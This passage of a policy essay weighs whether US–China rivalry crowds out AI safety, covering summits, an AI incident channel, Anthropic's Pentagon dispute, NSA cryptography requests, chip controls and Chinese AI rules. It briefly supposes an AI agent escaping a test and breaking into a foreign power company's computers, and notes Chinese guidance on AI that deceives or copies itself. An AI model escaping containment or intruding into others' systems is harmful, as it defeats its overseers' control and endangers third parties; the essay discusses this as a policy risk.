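But neither side gave up much by making the statement. It isn't a treaty, and nobody can check whether either side is complying, since an inspector would have to study the software that each country uses to command its nuclear forces. The United States had already promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop". A state may also reject full automation for its own reasons. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for retaliating even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Its designers considered making it fully automatic but decided to leave the final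 step to officers in a bunker. They made that decision without any agreement with the Americans, at one of the most hostile moments of the Cold War.

### A channel for AI incidents

Xi and Donald Trump met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The May summit produced a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, this phrase seems to leave AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room".

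The next round of talks, economic consultations held shortly before the Washington summit, included exchanges on AI, though still alongside trade (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead, and that they expected tighter American controls to follow.

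The Washington summit that ended on 25 September produced an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, due to meet again in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the official list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

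The American and Chinese texts match closely, except on what to call the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is trivial, but it shows that one government's account of what both accepted may be unreliable.

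An incident channel could help even states that distrust each other. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company. Officials in Beijing might take this for an attack, but they could learn from a quick call that it was an accident and how to stop the agent. The call would limit the damage, though it wouldn't make the escape less likely.

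A channel for crisis calls also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. Some analysts saw the September results as a step towards such a habit. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

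### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for guardrails on AI, which BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes as minimal. The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

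The Chinese account is different. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi proposed that the two countries coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It records no reply from Trump on the subject, no agreement on AI and nothing about military AI, although it records an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the military understanding.

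China may have agreed in private and seen no reason to publicise it, or Bessent may have described a friendly conversation as a commitment. Either way, the understanding is weaker than the one reached in Lima, which both governments published in nearly the same words.

Bessent's statements leave unclear how much human control is required. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first standard would require human involvement even when a single drone chooses a target, while the second might allow thousands of drones to choose targets as long as a general had approved the campaign. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that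 neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

### Guardrails without regulation

Trump's public statements about AI have been inconsistent. On 14 September he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told other leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

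Trump's remark to Reuters is the most direct evidence for the rivalry thesis in the record, because he named China as the limit on how much safety he would accept. His "hoax" remark points to a different obstacle, disbelief in the danger. Sears allowed for this in his third variable, leaders' beliefs, but a government that ignores a danger because it doesn't believe the warning hasn't sacrificed safety to competition. Trump has also promised the AI industry rapid growth for ordinary economic reasons.

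The Trump administration has mostly asked AI companies to police themselves. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord also covers protections against unintended system access, and Trump plans a ten-person oversight board (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). The protections bear on loss of control, since an AI agent that gets into systems it was not meant to reach has already escaped some of its limits. But a company can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead.

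Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Trump said it would coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). He also said it would protect the interests of all Americans and consult consumers, religious groups and others.

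As Sears would have predicted, the task force's stated goal is to stay ahead, and its referent object (the thing to be protected) is the nation. But a body led by an intelligence chief could be well placed to notice that a model was dangerous. Leicht's concern about secrecy applies here, because people outside the government might never learn what the task force found.

### A limit the Pentagon refused

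Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the closest a company has come so far to refusing a government something it wanted for national security. Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its AI, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

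Courts have disagreed about whether the government could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, which was made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The ruling still stood in mid-November, though Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

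This may be weaker evidence for Sears than it first appears. A domestic actor asked for restraint, and the state punished it, but the government's argument was about who controls a military supplier. Generals would probably dislike a contractor's veto even if China were no threat. Two months after the appeals ruling, Bessent praised an understanding with China to keep humans involved in military decisions, which is close to one of the limits Anthropic had wanted. The administration may have objected less to the limit than to letting a company set it.

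### Weak codes and dangerous DNA

The measures against misuse give Sears's critics more evidence. In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their AI research on cryptography and limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In a joint statement on 5 December they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks.

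An American security agency was asking American companies to slow down in a field where they led, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that speed always takes priority. Banks and hospitals around the world use many of the same codes, so keeping a method of attack from criminals would protect people in China too.

The NSA might also want to use the weaknesses itself. It has pursued both aims before. In the 1970s it helped strengthen a new American encryption standard, DES, against a kind of attack that academic researchers didn't yet know about, but it also persuaded IBM, which designed DES, to accept a short key. In 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a DES key in under three days by trying keys one after another. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued for disclosing the new weaknesses carefully but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries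 will stay in one country or a few companies.

*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's plan for winning the AI race, includes a safeguard against biological weapons. It recommends that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check customers, and that this be enforced rather than left to voluntary promises. It also recommends that the government test the most capable models for national security risks. Both proposals count against premise 3, since they would protect other countries too. But officials missed the 90-day deadline that Trump set in May 2025 for revising the existing rules on DNA screening.

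### Chips and rare earths

Both governments have been much more willing to use the law against each other. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and tightened the limits again just before the Shenzhen meeting. Also in November, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology, because a company that can't import a chip may still be able to rent one over the internet. Some restricted chips still reach China. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) values the restricted Nvidia chips held by Chinese companies and the Chinese military at $10 billion.

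These rules bind exporters and are mainly meant to limit a rival's power, but American policy hasn't always put rivalry first. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Commercial interests can weaken measures against a rival as well as safety rules.

China has used its control over the supply of rare earths, the metals that go into magnets and chip-making equipment, as leverage. In October 2025 it announced export controls that required case-by-case review of rare earths meant for the most advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. It suspended these controls the next month as part of a trade truce with the United States, which the two countries' leaders have since extended. Earlier controls on rare earths remained, and the White House was still complaining about supplies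 in September 2026.

China shares some of its AI technology openly. Its companies publish the strongest models that anyone can download, and its government promotes their use abroad. Asia Times reports that 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, formed AI partnerships with China in July 2026. Releasing the models for free wins China influence, but it also creates a risk of misuse.

### China's rules for its own companies

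China's domestic AI rules count against the view that a race must lead to deregulation. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow binding rules on training data and content. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Companies that only do research or use a model internally are exempt.

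A 2024 technical document describes how to test a model. The company must write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and show that it refuses at least 95 per cent of them. The company must also write another 500 that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. Most of the listed risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial violations and personal rights. According to the introduction, companies should also watch for models that might help make biological or chemical weapons, and for long-term dangers such as AI that deceives people or copies itself.

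China has been willing to burden its AI companies during a race with the United States, but mainly to protect the Communist Party's control over information. Neither side in the debate over Sears says much about this security motive. China's guidance on loss of control over AI is less strict. A government-backed safety framework, revised in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles, but companies don't have to follow it. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for better monitoring of AI risks but don't limit what anyone may build.

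Because of the exemption for research, the rules for public services might never apply to a model that escaped during internal testing. Such a model could do serious harm before the company had offered it to any customer.

### Sorting the record

The last column of this table is a judgment about which view each measure supports. "Critics" means people who think that states can treat AI as a national security matter and still reduce the danger.

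| Measure | Main threat | Does it bind anyone? | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement on nuclear decisions, 2024 | Nuclear war through machine error | No | Critics, weakly |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Escalation after an accident | No | Fits both |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Autonomous military action | No, and no joint text | Fits both |
| Voluntary accord with six companies | Loss of control, cyberattack | No | Thesis, weakly |
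| Super Intelligence Force | Loss of the American lead | It coordinates federal agencies | Thesis |
| Trump's opposition to robust regulation | None | No | Thesis, though disbelief also explains it |
| Designation of Anthropic | A supplier's influence over military AI | Yes | Thesis, weakly |
| NSA request on cryptography | Cyberattack | No | Fits both |
| DNA screening and model tests | Misuse | Only if agencies enforce it | Critics |
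| American chip controls | A rival's dominance | Yes | Thesis |
| China's rules on public AI services | Political content, some misuse | Yes | Critics, but mostly on lesser dangers |
| China's rare earth controls | A rival's dominance | Yes, with some suspended | Thesis |

The third column shows that the two governments have written binding rules to weaken each other and, in China, to control what people read, but the measures most directly related to losing control of AI are not binding. This pattern is more informative than a total of the last column, because several rows reflect the views of one president.

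Sears would say that rivalry explains this, but a peaceful world might show some of the same pattern, because officials first use the powers they already have. Both governments had export control laws when the AI race began, and they could apply them to chips and metals without anyone's consent. Neither had a law against building an AI that might escape, and a limit that bound only one country would only partly protect that country's people.

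### Misuse and loss of control

The national security view works fairly well for misuse and cyberattacks. Officials understand threats such as stolen passwords and poisoned cities, and they have agencies whose job is to prevent them. They have asked for restraint in cryptography and proposed enforceable checks on DNA orders. But each country mostly takes these measures alone. The results of the September summit include cooperation against drug traffickers but nothing comparable on terrorists who might use AI, even though both states have reason to fear them.

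Cyberattacks are harder to treat as a shared threat than terrorism, because each government attacks the other's computers. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw a drop in Chinese intrusions over the following year, but in 2018 American officials accused China of breaking the agreement. So a narrow deal between rivals can change behaviour for a while. The agreement covered a kind of theft that the United States said it didn't practise, and it did not restrict ordinary spying.

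The rivalry thesis is better supported on loss of control. Xi has called for human control of AI at two summits, but according to the official accounts he did not propose any limit that China would accept. Trump says he opposes limits that would let China catch up. The two leaders may disagree about the size of the danger, and they have little reason to trust each other. In the game from the atomic case, either problem alone could be enough to prevent restraint.

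Evidence is most limited on whether either government would slow its own best AI project because it was dangerous, which is the question that matters most for Sears's thesis. OpenAI and Anthropic have announced delays, which they described as their own decisions, and neither government has publicly ordered one. If either government ordered a leading company to delay its work while a foreign competitor continued, that would be strong evidence against the thesis, even if the delay lasted only a few weeks.

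The Shenzhen understanding could provide a smaller test sooner. In 2024 the American and Chinese governments published the same sentence about nuclear weapons. If they did this for military AI and defined what counts as a major military action, each could at least accuse the other of breaking that commitment.
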